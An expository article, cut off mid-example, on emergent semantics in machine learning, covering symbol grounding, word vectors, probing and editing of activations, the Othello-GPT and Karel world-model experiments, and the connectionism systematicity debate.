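# Emergent semantics in machine learning, and whether symbolic and sub-symbolic explanations can be reconciled

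## Meaning in symbols and meaning in learned vectors

Emergent semantics is meaning that a system's internal states acquire through training or use, without anyone assigning it. In machine learning, the term applies mainly to neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units (the weights) until the network gives good outputs. The trained network may hold a great deal of information about horses, chess or English grammar, stored as patterns of numbers whose meanings no programmer specified.

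In an older, symbolic tradition of artificial intelligence, people write facts and rules in a formal language, and a program draws conclusions from them. The program can print the facts and rules that led to its answer. The complete account of a neural network's answer is a list of multiplications and additions, billions of them in a large language model, and a reader learns little from it. Cognitive scientists argued in the 1980s over how these two kinds of explanation relate, and researchers can now study the question through experiments on trained networks.

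### Two facts and one rule

A symbolic representation states knowledge as discrete named items and explicit rules. It can be very small. Here are two facts about an animal called Kito, and one rule:

- horse(Kito)
- striped(Kito)
- for any X, if horse(X) and striped(X), then zebra(X)

A program that substitutes Kito for X finds both conditions among its facts and adds a new fact, zebra(Kito), that nobody entered. In computing, an ontology is a much larger collection of such statements that defines the categories of a domain and the relations between them.

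The program's derivation does not depend on what the words mean. If horse, striped and zebra are renamed p17, q4 and r9 throughout, the derivation runs as before and ends in r9(Kito). *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) makes this independence from meaning a central part of its definition of a symbol system. Such a system has arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them, which are themselves strings of tokens. The manipulation depends only on the tokens' shape and consists of combining and recombining simple tokens into composite ones. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, with its strings standing for objects or describing states of affairs.

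Harnad required all of these conditions together because some of them are too easy to meet on their own. Anyone can interpret a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the thermostat contains no such rule, so it acts in accordance with the rule without following it. The same is true of a neural network whose outputs happen to fit a simple formula.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) gave three good reasons to put knowledge into this form, with science and law in mind: many people can access the knowledge, different people can reliably check whether a conclusion follows, and novices can apply the rules with little experience of the subject. A reader who doubts zebra(Kito) can check three lines. If Kito turns out to be a painted pony, one of those lines is false, and the reader can find out which.

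### Words as lists of numbers

As symbols, "horse", "cow" and "teapot" are three different strings, and "horse" is no closer to "cow" than to "teapot". In a distributed, or sub-symbolic, representation, a pattern over many numbers carries the information, and the individual numbers need not mean anything alone. Word vectors are the simplest case. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and a training program can use a large body of text to give each word a vector, so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors. The method relies on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

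Real word vectors often run to hundreds of numbers. The invented ones below have four; the last column comes into play further down.

| Word | Vector | The same vector after a rotation of the axes |
|---|---|---|
| horse | (4, 2, 2, 1) | (4.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5) |
| foal | (4, 1, 2, 2) | (4.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5) |
| cow | (2, 4, 2, 1) | (4.5, −0.5, 1.5, −1.5) |
| calf | (1, 4, 2, 3) | (5, −2, 0, −1) |
| teapot | (−1, 2, −2, 4) | (1.5, −4.5, −0.5, 1.5) |

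The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For horse and cow, the sum is 8 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 21. Each vector has length 5 (the square root of 16 + 4 + 4 + 1), so the similarity is 21/25, or 0.84. For horse and teapot, the products are −4, 4, −4 and 4, which add up to 0, so the similarity is 0.

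Vectors also allow arithmetic with words. To ask what stands to cow as foal stands to horse, subtract horse from foal and add cow:

(4, 1, 2, 2) − (4, 2, 2, 1) + (2, 4, 2, 1) = (2, 3, 2, 2)

The answer should be the word nearest to this point. Calf is √3 away, about 1.73, but cow is closer, at √2, or about 1.41. Taken literally, the result is that foal is to horse as cow is to cow. Analogy tests usually avoid this by excluding the input words from the possible answers, and critics object that the exclusion accounts for much of the tests' success. In the table it accounts for all of it. Calf is cow's nearest neighbour, so once horse, foal and cow are excluded, a program that skipped the arithmetic and chose the word nearest to cow would also answer "calf". A good score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of a consistent "young of" relation than it looks, unless the tester also reports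 the score from choosing the nearest neighbour alone.

Suppose we leave the points where they are and rotate the axes so that the new coordinates of a vector (a, b, c, d) are half of a + b + c + d, half of a − b + c − d, half of a + b − c − d, and half of a − b − c + d. All twenty numbers in the table change, but every distance between points stays the same. For example, the differences between horse and cow were 2, −2, 0 and 0 before the rotation and are 0, 2, 0 and 2 after it, which both give a distance of √8. The cosines and the ranking of answers to the analogy don't change either.

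Suppose someone saw that the original fourth number was 1 for horse and cow, 2 for foal and 3 for calf, and concluded that it stood for youth. After the rotation, the fourth number is 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −1, which no longer tracks youth. The original values of 1, 1, 2 and 3 can still be recovered by subtracting the second and third new numbers from the first, adding the fourth and halving the result. The numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input are called activations. Because a rotation can spread a property across several of them, researchers look for a feature, the internal counterpart of some property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single number. Individual numbers can still matter in a real network, since some of its operations treat each one separately.

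Smolensky drew attention to the geometry of the vectors. Symbolic tokens are simply different from one another, but vectors can be close together or far apart, and these distances largely determine how a network treats new cases.

### The phrase "emergent semantics"

The phrase "emergent semantics" comes from database research. Santini and Jain used it in the title of *Interfaces for emergent semantics in multimedia databases* (1999), and again with Amarnath Gupta in *Emergent Semantics through Interaction in Image Databases* (2001).

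In an essay for Staab's collection *Emergent Semantics* (2002), Santini explained that an ordinary database has its meaning fixed in advance, while a collection of pictures does not. A row that reads "Dupont DPTDNS45E52B203K 95000" means nothing until a schema declares that the columns hold a name, an Italian fiscal code and a salary in dollars. Someone who knows how the codes work can also tell that Dupont is a woman born on 12 May 1945, but whether that belongs to the meaning of the record depends on what the designers built into the data type. Pictures have no schema, so a picture of Umberto Eco in conversation with Thomas Aquinas would be a lie on the front page of a newspaper but apt in its book section. Santini proposed letting users group images and say which ones they found alike, while the database adjusted its measure of similarity to match, so that the meaning would take shape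 during the session.

In *Emergent Semantics Principles and Issues*, Aberer, Cudré-Mauroux and colleagues (2004) applied the phrase to many databases that have to exchange data without a central authority. Two firms may define even "employee" differently, if only one of them counts trainees and students in summer jobs. An ontology settles such definitions by agreement beforehand, which fails when the parties did not foresee the question. Aberer and colleagues wanted pairs of systems to negotiate local mappings between their vocabularies, and hoped that wider agreement would emerge from these mappings, though no participant ever saw the whole network.

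In both of these uses the meaning comes out of interaction between parties who have purposes of their own, and a user who groups pictures can usually say what the group has in common. Machine learning kept the idea that nobody lays the meaning down beforehand and dropped the negotiating parties. What shapes the internal states is the training task. *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper on reading and controlling the internal states of language models, collects early examples. *Representation Engineering* (2023) cites work by Radford and colleagues from 2017, who trained a model only to predict the next piece of text in product reviews and found in it a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. Networks trained to play chess acquired human chess concepts, and some image models picked up the depth of a scene. (The similar-sounding "emergent abilities" is a different topic.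 It concerns skills that appear, or seem to appear, abruptly as models grow.)

When no parties negotiate what a state means, researchers have to work out its meaning by investigation. The dispute over reconciliation depends mostly on the methods they use to do this.

### Below the symbol, and off the dictionary

In the 1980s, modelling thought with neural networks was called connectionism. Smolensky called his version the subsymbolic paradigm because its basic elements are constituents of symbols. His example was a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tense. A person describes that task with the words "go" and "went", but the network's units stood for much finer features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" was a large pattern over many of them. People had chosen the features in this model. In networks with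 hidden units, which represent neither input nor output, training determines what those units compute. Smolensky listed analysing what they come to represent among the tasks for future research.

Smolensky's main hypothesis was that skilled and intuitive behaviour has a complete, formal and precise description only at the level of the units. A description in everyday concepts will leave something out, stay informal, or hold only approximately. He therefore rejected the view that networks are merely a new kind of hardware for symbolic programs, and compared symbolic and subsymbolic models to classical and quantum mechanics. He made an exception for conscious rule-following, such as a beginner working through a physics problem by the book, where he expected a symbolic description to fit quite closely. He said that he was formulating the approach, not arguing for its merits, and he thought that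 substantial evidence was at least a decade away. His subject was the human mind, so anyone who applies the hypothesis to language models has to test it afresh.

Harnad worried that if a program treats r9(Kito) and zebra(Kito) identically, the link to actual zebras exists only in the minds of the people who read its output. He asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese characters. A codebreaker who already speaks another language might make progress, but a person with no first language would go from entry to entry without ever learning what any of them meant. The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols in a system could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. Grounding is the link between a symbol and the things in the world that it is meant to stand for.

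Harnad's own proposal started from the senses. A system would first form "iconic" representations, copies of its sensory input that let it tell one sight from another. From these it would extract "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. The names "horse" and "stripes" would attach to these categorical representations. A description such as "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes" could then inherit its grounding from its parts, so someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the categorical features. He did not consider them symbol systems, because he accepted Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks do not recombine their parts according to a formal syntax. That claim is still disputed.

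Two of his footnotes are relevant to present-day language models. In one, he noted that the dictionary was only an illustration, and that the task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature available. A model trained on text alone is in a similar situation. In the other, he limited the problem to theories of the mind. He saw no reason to demand that an ungrounded system's symbols have meaning of their own if the system does everything its builders want, though he suspected that robots and vision systems would perform better with grounding.

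### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, the token's embedding. From there on, each position in the text has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The network consists of a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer adds something to the running vector:

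new vector = old vector + contribution of the attention heads + contribution of the feed-forward block

An attention head moves information between positions. In a model that predicts the next token, the head computes for each position how much weight to give that position and every earlier one, then combines information from them in those proportions. A layer has several heads, each with its own weights, so each can pick out different information. The feed-forward block then processes the combined information at each position separately. Most designs add the heads' output to each position's vector before the feed-forward block runs, then add the block's output. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier continuations.

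In a hypothetical model completing the text "Kito is a striped horse, so Kito is a", one head might fetch information from "striped" to the last position and another from "horse", and a feed-forward block might combine the two to make "zebra" a more likely next word. Training does not force the work to be divided this neatly, and only experiments can show what the heads of a given model do. Every layer reads from and adds to the same running vector, which makes experiments easier because a researcher can inspect or change that vector at any depth. A model can also store more features than the vector has numbers by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition.

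A language model's starting vectors need not carry any of the meaning. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes a transformer whose embeddings were made from pictures of the written tokens and kept frozen during training. These embeddings cluster by token length, because longer tokens make denser pictures. In the trained embeddings of Mistral Nemo, another language model, words for numbers, professions and animals tend to lie near others of the same kind. The paper concludes that in the model with frozen embeddings, semantic structure must arise entirely in the later layers. Its evidence includes two-dimensional plots, which are a poor way to show that something is absent, but the design is enough to support this conclusion, because the embeddings encode only the appearance of the tokens and training never changes them.

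### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the property is known, stores the activations at one layer, fits the probe to some of them and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. For the animals in the table, a linear probe for youth could check whether the fourth number is above 1.5. This probe classifies all four animals correctly, but it also classifies the teapot, whose fourth number is 4, as a young animal. A probe returns an answer for any input, so its accuracy on animals doesn't show that it is reliable on anything else.

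High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the next layer of the toy network only outputs "moo" if the second number is larger than the first and "neigh" otherwise. It outputs "neigh" for horse and foal, and "moo" for cow and calf. The probe for youth is still perfect, even though youth has no effect on the output. A flexible probe may also work out the answer by itself. If the activations held only a word's spelling, a large enough probe could memorise which spellings name young animals. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by fitting the same probe to an untrained network, or to shuffled labels, for comparison.

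Researchers test what information a network uses by intervening on it, which means changing an activation and observing the output. They may set the activation to zero, replace it with its value from another input, or move the vector along a chosen direction. In the toy network, lowering the fourth number in calf's vector from 3 to 1 makes the probe classify it as an adult but doesn't change the output. Swapping the first two numbers changes the output from "moo" to "neigh". Interventions can also mislead. An edited vector may be one that no real input would produce, and later layers may then react strangely. If another part of the network carries the same information, editing the first part may have no effect even though the network normally relies on it. A direction labeled "youth" may also carry size, so that the edit changes both.

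Probing a model's vectors and editing them are most convincing when done together. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied two transformer language models, BART and T5, on texts that describe changing situations. A linear probe could recover each entity's current properties and relations from the models' vectors, and editing those vectors predictably changed the text the models then wrote. Li and colleagues conclude that prediction in these models rests "at least in part" on representations of meaning, and that these representations can be learned from text alone.

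This partly counters the dictionary argument, because the vectors track a described situation and don't just record which words tend to occur together. It doesn't settle the matter, because Harnad asked for a link between the word "horse" and actual horses, and a link between the word and a model of what the text has said about a horse can still depend entirely on text.

### Three senses of reconciliation

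The claim that symbolic and sub-symbolic explanations can be reconciled may mean that the network implements a symbolic procedure. This is true only if the network's internal states can be matched with the procedure's symbols so that the steps correspond on every input the claim covers. If a transformer implemented the zebra rule, researchers would find a state for horse(Kito), a state for striped(Kito) and a later state for zebra(Kito) that depends on both, and erasing the striped state would also erase the zebra state. This standard is weaker than Harnad's definition of a symbol system, since the rule need not exist anywhere in the network as a string of tokens. His thermostat would still fail to meet it, because the intermediate steps have to match as well as the inputs and outputs.

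The claim may also be that a symbolic description approximates what the network does, which was Smolensky's view of intuition. Engineers can use Newton's mechanics to build bridges, although it fails for electrons, because physicists know where it fails. A symbolic description of a network likewise needs to come with the range of inputs it covers and its error rate within that range, because otherwise any error could be excused as part of the approximation.

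The remaining possibility is to combine the two in a neurosymbolic system. A network takes a photograph as input and outputs "horse" and "striped", and a separate program applies the rule that a striped horse is a zebra. The rule is written in plain text and produces the answer, so nobody has to search the network for it. But the network's symbols may not mean what their names suggest. If the network had learned to swap the names "horse" and "striped", the system would still label every zebra correctly, because the rule only checks that both are present. This fault is known as a reasoning shortcut. Harnad wanted a more closely integrated hybrid, with no independent symbolic module, and expected the symbolic functions to grow out of the sensory categories.

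### What a checkable explanation requires

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output, rather than just any computation that fits the output. A full printout of weights and activations is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it is of limited use to a human reader. An explanation can also be easy to read but unfaithful. For example, "It is a horse with stripes, so it is a zebra" might agree with every answer of an image classifier that actually responds to the dry grass behind the animals.

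A checkable explanation is one that a person can understand, test against the system, and find wrong if it is wrong. Someone explaining the classifier would have to say which activations stand for stripes and how another person can read them. They would also have to predict the output when someone edits those activations or shows the classifier a zebra on a tennis court. An explanation that only its author can apply lacks both advantages Smolensky gave for putting knowledge into explicit rules, which were that many people could access the knowledge and would agree on what followed from it.

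Naming a learned direction requires particular care. Harnad used the phrase "hermeneutic hall of mirrors" to describe how people project their own meanings onto a system's symbols and then mistake them for the system's understanding. A researcher who names a direction in a network "stripes" after looking at a few dozen images that activate it also projects onto it everything people know about stripes. The direction may respond to any set of parallel high-contrast lines, including barcodes and park railings, and a test that used only photographs of zebras and horses would not reveal this.

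## Board positions and program states found inside sequence models

Games and simple programming languages let researchers check a probe of a sequence model against a complete set of correct answers, which nobody can write down for a language model that has just read a paragraph about horses. A short program can replay a list of moves and print the board, or run some code and print the state after each instruction. Researchers can then compare these states with what they read from a network that never saw them in training. Two experiments of this kind, one on the board game Othello and one on a small language for steering a robot, are often cited in debates about whether a model trained only on text can learn what the text is about.

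### Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. In the version used here, black discs start on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Each move must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens on C5, the disc on D5 turns black, White has only E4 left, and White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6. The game transcript records only "C5", not the flip, so a reader has to work out the colour of each square from the moves so far.

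Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such transcripts. (Belinda Li was the first author of the BART and T5 study.) It has eight layers, a running vector of 512 numbers, and 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. Starting from random weights, it learned to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Its training data included no boards or rules, and no information that C4 is next to C5. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a version trained on a much smaller set of championship games, the rate was 5.17%. When Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that opens on C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised transcripts.

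Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% error rate on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the random network. The researchers concluded that the trained network represented the board, but in a non-linear form.

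Linear probes had performed poorly because the squares were labelled by colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled them "mine", "yours" and "empty" relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy. In a game that opens C5, C6, D4 stays black for the first two moves, but it is "yours" when White is to move and "mine" when it is Black's turn again. Write m = 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and t = 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc's colour is then m × t, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why it had worked with the colour labels. People describe Othello in black and white, but the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of own and enemy discs.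 Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning about projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

An accuracy figure also needs a sensible baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Judging by the reported scores, this baseline gets roughly four squares in five right. The linear probe for black and white scores lower, at about 75%. The linear probe for mine and yours closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so it is recovering the colour changes, which the transcript does not record.

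### Editing a square

To test whether the network uses its board to choose a move, both teams edited the board and watched the predictions. For example, after Black opens with C5, the activations can be changed so that the probe reads D5 as white. On the edited board, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but not C6. The input still contains only the move C5, so if the predictions shift to those five squares, the edit must have caused it. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 edits like this one, which produce boards no legal game can reach, and another 1,000 that produce reachable boards.

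Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe gave the desired answer, and repeated this at each later layer. Nanda and colleagues instead added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the running vector at every layer. To test the edits, the researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board. If there were five legal moves, they took the top five predictions and counted one error for each illegal square included and one for each legal square missing.

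| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

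Under this scoring, every wrong square comes with a missing one, so an average of 0.12 errors means that at least 94% of edits produced no error. This is strong evidence that the model's internal board affects its predictions, though the edit generally has to cover several layers to work, possibly because later layers can still access information from before the edit.

The same test can give the opposite result. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board linearly, but that only deep networks use this encoding to make predictions.

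### Rules for one corner of the board

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board after every move, as a person would, in a game that lasts up to 60 moves. Researchers understand part of what it does instead. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the list of squares already played to the current position, and that from that layer on, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the mover's own earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

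Working out who owns each disc is harder, and the network seems to do it with many local rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) cite one neuron from earlier work. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs", meaning they belong to the player who has just moved. This is often right because the four squares lie in a line running in from the edge. But A4 might have been legal because of a different line, in which case B4 and C4 keep their colours and other parts of the network must correct the mistake. On this account, Othello-GPT flips discs using many rules of thumb, each tied to particular squares, rather than a general procedure, and together these rules nearly always produce the right board.

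Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions, such as "is E2 mine?" In layer 5, which helps to pick out legal moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

To test whether the rules matter, they picked two patterns of discs that would each make the same square legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched the diagonal. For squares other than the 12 playable ones around the centre, the network's probability for the move fell to under 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions where the diagonal made the move legal, and in 0.76% of those where the row did. Falls that large were rare in both cases, and the average drop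 in probability was only twice as large for the diagonal, 0.062 against 0.031. The rules do affect the network's predictions, but the network has other ways to reach the same answer, and about half of the neurons in that layer don't fit a short rule.

Othello-GPT meets the strictest sense of reconciliation only in part. Its internal state matches the symbolic board square by square, and editing that state has the consequences expected from the rules of Othello, but the steps by which the network arrives at the state don't match the rulebook. The claim that it keeps track of the board can be checked and has passed most of its checks, but what researchers have found inside the network doesn't support the claim that it applies the rules.

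### Where the board is blurred

Nanda and colleagues found an exception to the first of these explanations too. From about move 30, the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the board right, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Late in a game most empty squares are legal, so a simple shortcut may be enough to predict the legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changes its predictions at that stage, with 0.11 errors on average against 1.99 without the edit, so the network probably uses both the shortcut and the board.

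Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a harsher test on five architectures: a transformer, two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a running state forward instead of using attention. They didn't look inside the networks. They assigned each board a label of 0 or 1 by coin toss, trained the network a little further on some examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest, repeating this with many sets of labels. If a network generalises from the board, two games that reach the same board by different routes should get the same label, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones. The networks had only a weak tendency to do this. They tended to group positions by their legal next moves, so that two quite different boards with the same legal moves were treated much alike. (The same team found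 that a transformer could predict planetary orbits well without having learned the law behind them.)

Training on next moves helps explain the result. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separated board squares that affect the next legal moves from those that don't. Training directly encourages the model to learn the first kind, because getting such a square wrong leads to a wrong prediction. The model can still learn the second kind in two ways. Information about such a square may be useful later in the game, when the model can retrieve it from earlier positions. The model also uses the same weights at every position, including ones where that square does affect the next legal moves.

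Rofin and colleagues retraced a training run and measured how strongly each of these influences pushed the network towards its final representation of each square. On their scale, the total push was between 12.1 and 19.1 for squares that mattered to the next move, and between 4.4 and 10.1 for the others (95% confidence intervals). For those other squares, the direct push was indistinguishable from zero. Linear probes also read them less accurately, so the network represents the board most clearly where the next move depends on it.

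Part of the disagreement is over the term "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) uses it for an internal representation from which someone could reconstruct the hidden state, and Othello-GPT has one. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to generalise from that state when it learns a new task, which Othello-GPT largely fails to do. Using the board to explain a single prediction requires only the first property, while reusing the network for a different task requires both.

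Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, drew a more favourable conclusion from seven language models, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, though asking for two moves in a row raised the error to between 2.8% and 6.2%. They then used linear maps to align one model's vectors with another's and found similarities of roughly 70% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes. But this compares the models with each other rather than with the true board. The aligned models had also seen only 20,000 games, and those trained on random play still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so what the models had in common was not yet an accurate board.

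### A robot's position, read from the program

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer to predict the next token in texts containing programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles and markers. The programs used five instructions (move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker, pick one up) and no loops or conditions. Each of the half a million training texts contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program of six to ten instructions that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Given five new pairs, the transformer wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

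The texts never show the grid halfway through a program. Jin and Rinard ran each unfinished program as the model was writing it, and trained probes to predict from the model's activations which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The combined accuracy was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for one with two hidden layers. Over the second half of training, this accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

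But if the activations held only the starting grid and the instructions so far, the probes might have learned to run the programs themselves. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. In one version, left and right trade places. In the other, all five instructions get new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward. They kept the same programs and activations, recomputed the robot's path under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict that path. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should do about as well as the old ones.

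| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, and Jin and Rinard rejected the idea that the activations hold only a list of instructions. The control is good, but its two versions have opposite weaknesses. Swapping left and right leaves the task equally hard but mostly just mirrors the robot's path, so a probe can easily compute the new answer from the true state, and one would expect a small drop. Reassigning all five instructions produces a larger drop, but it also makes four of them turn the robot instead of two. The robot's direction then depends on more of the program, and some of the drop may come from that extra difficulty. The most flexible probe still reached 76.1% with meanings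 the model had never encountered, which shows that much of a high score can come from the probe's own computation.

Jin and Rinard also argue that the model represents states the program has yet to reach, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two instructions ahead, their best probe scored 77.3%, while repeating the current state would score 75.6%. One instruction ahead, the probe did worse than repeating the current state. Their control, which they call an intervention, changes the meanings but not the activations, so it doesn't show that the model uses the robot's state to write the next instruction. The Othello edits do show that the Othello model uses the board state to predict the next move.

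### Does this count as meaning?

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, the text itself, can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never seen the things they write about, and it fails when the other person needs help with something new. Like Harnad's dictionary, the example is about reference, the connection between words and things. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

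Like the BART and T5 study, the two experiments count against the idea that predicting text teaches a model only which tokens tend to follow which. Othello-GPT learned, and uses, a hidden state that produces the transcripts. According to Jin and Rinard, Bender and Koller conceded that meaning could be learned from programs paired with tests, provided the developer had built in the ability to recognise and interpret a test. The pairs of grids in the Karel texts are such tests, and the model was an ordinary next-token predictor with no such ability built in, so if the control holds up, Bender and Koller's condition was too strict.

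Othello-GPT has the structure of the board but no connection to any particular board, so what its internal states refer to is a separate question. No number of transcripts can determine which physical corner of a board is A1, because the starting position looks the same after a half-turn, with black on D4 and E5. Every legal game therefore has a rotated twin that is also legal and, in random play, equally likely.

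Whether the rotated board matters depends on one's theory of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, hold that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. People understand "prime number" and "justice", for example, without being able to point at one. On this view the rotation doesn't matter, because everything a player needs to know about A1 lies in its relations to the other squares. They add that the only way to tell whether a model has meanings is to examine how its internal states relate to one another, since its architecture, training data and objective can't settle the question. That makes probing and editing the right kind of evidence. Othello is a favourable case for them, though, because a square on a board is little more than its place among the others, while a concept like "horse" involves more than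 its relations to cows and foals.

Others agree that meaning requires reference but deny that reference requires senses or a body. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, think a model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in the same way. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that the central one is referential, meaning whether an internal state is about something in the world. In their view, a state is about something because it has the right causal history. They think some language models have such a history, particularly those that developers have trained further on human ratings of their answers, and that adding a camera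 or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

Researchers can't use probes and edits to decide between these theories, because a supporter of any of them can accept all the results of the Othello and Karel experiments. The experiments measure what a network's states track and how those states affect its output. A probe can't find a causal history in the activations. To establish one, researchers would have to look at where the training data came from and what the training rewarded.

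## Abstract rules inside a large language model

Each rule that researchers found in Othello-GPT applies to particular squares, whereas the zebra rule contains a variable, X, so it works for any animal. A central issue in the 1980s dispute over connectionism was whether networks can have anything like variables. In 2025, researchers reported finding variables in several large language models and suggested that this could help resolve the dispute.

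### The systematicity dispute

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think related things. Anyone who can think that the horse is chasing the cow, for example, can also think that the cow is chasing the horse. They explained this by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts. The two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one can build the other. Connectionists proposed to do without such structured expressions, so they had no obvious explanation for why a network that represented the first thought should be able to represent the second.

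A connectionist could reply that a network can be wired to build structured expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this, but thought that such a network would only be the hardware for a symbolic mind. *Systematicity redux*, a later article, describes their challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it isn't an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a symbolic system, it isn't an alternative to the symbolic account.

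Smolensky's reply was a way to store structure in a vector without giving each part its own place. Simply adding word vectors doesn't work, because horse + cow equals cow + horse, and the sum doesn't show which animal is chasing. In 1990 he proposed giving each role a vector as well, and multiplying each filler (the thing that occupies the role) by its role before adding. Take the first two numbers from the earlier word table, so that horse is (4, 2) and cow is (2, 4). Let the chaser role be (1, 1) and the chased role (1, −1). The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other:

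- horse as chaser: (4, 2) ⊗ (1, 1) = (4, 4, 2, 2)
- cow as chased: (2, 4) ⊗ (1, −1) = (2, −2, 4, −4)
- the horse is chasing the cow: (6, 2, 6, −2)

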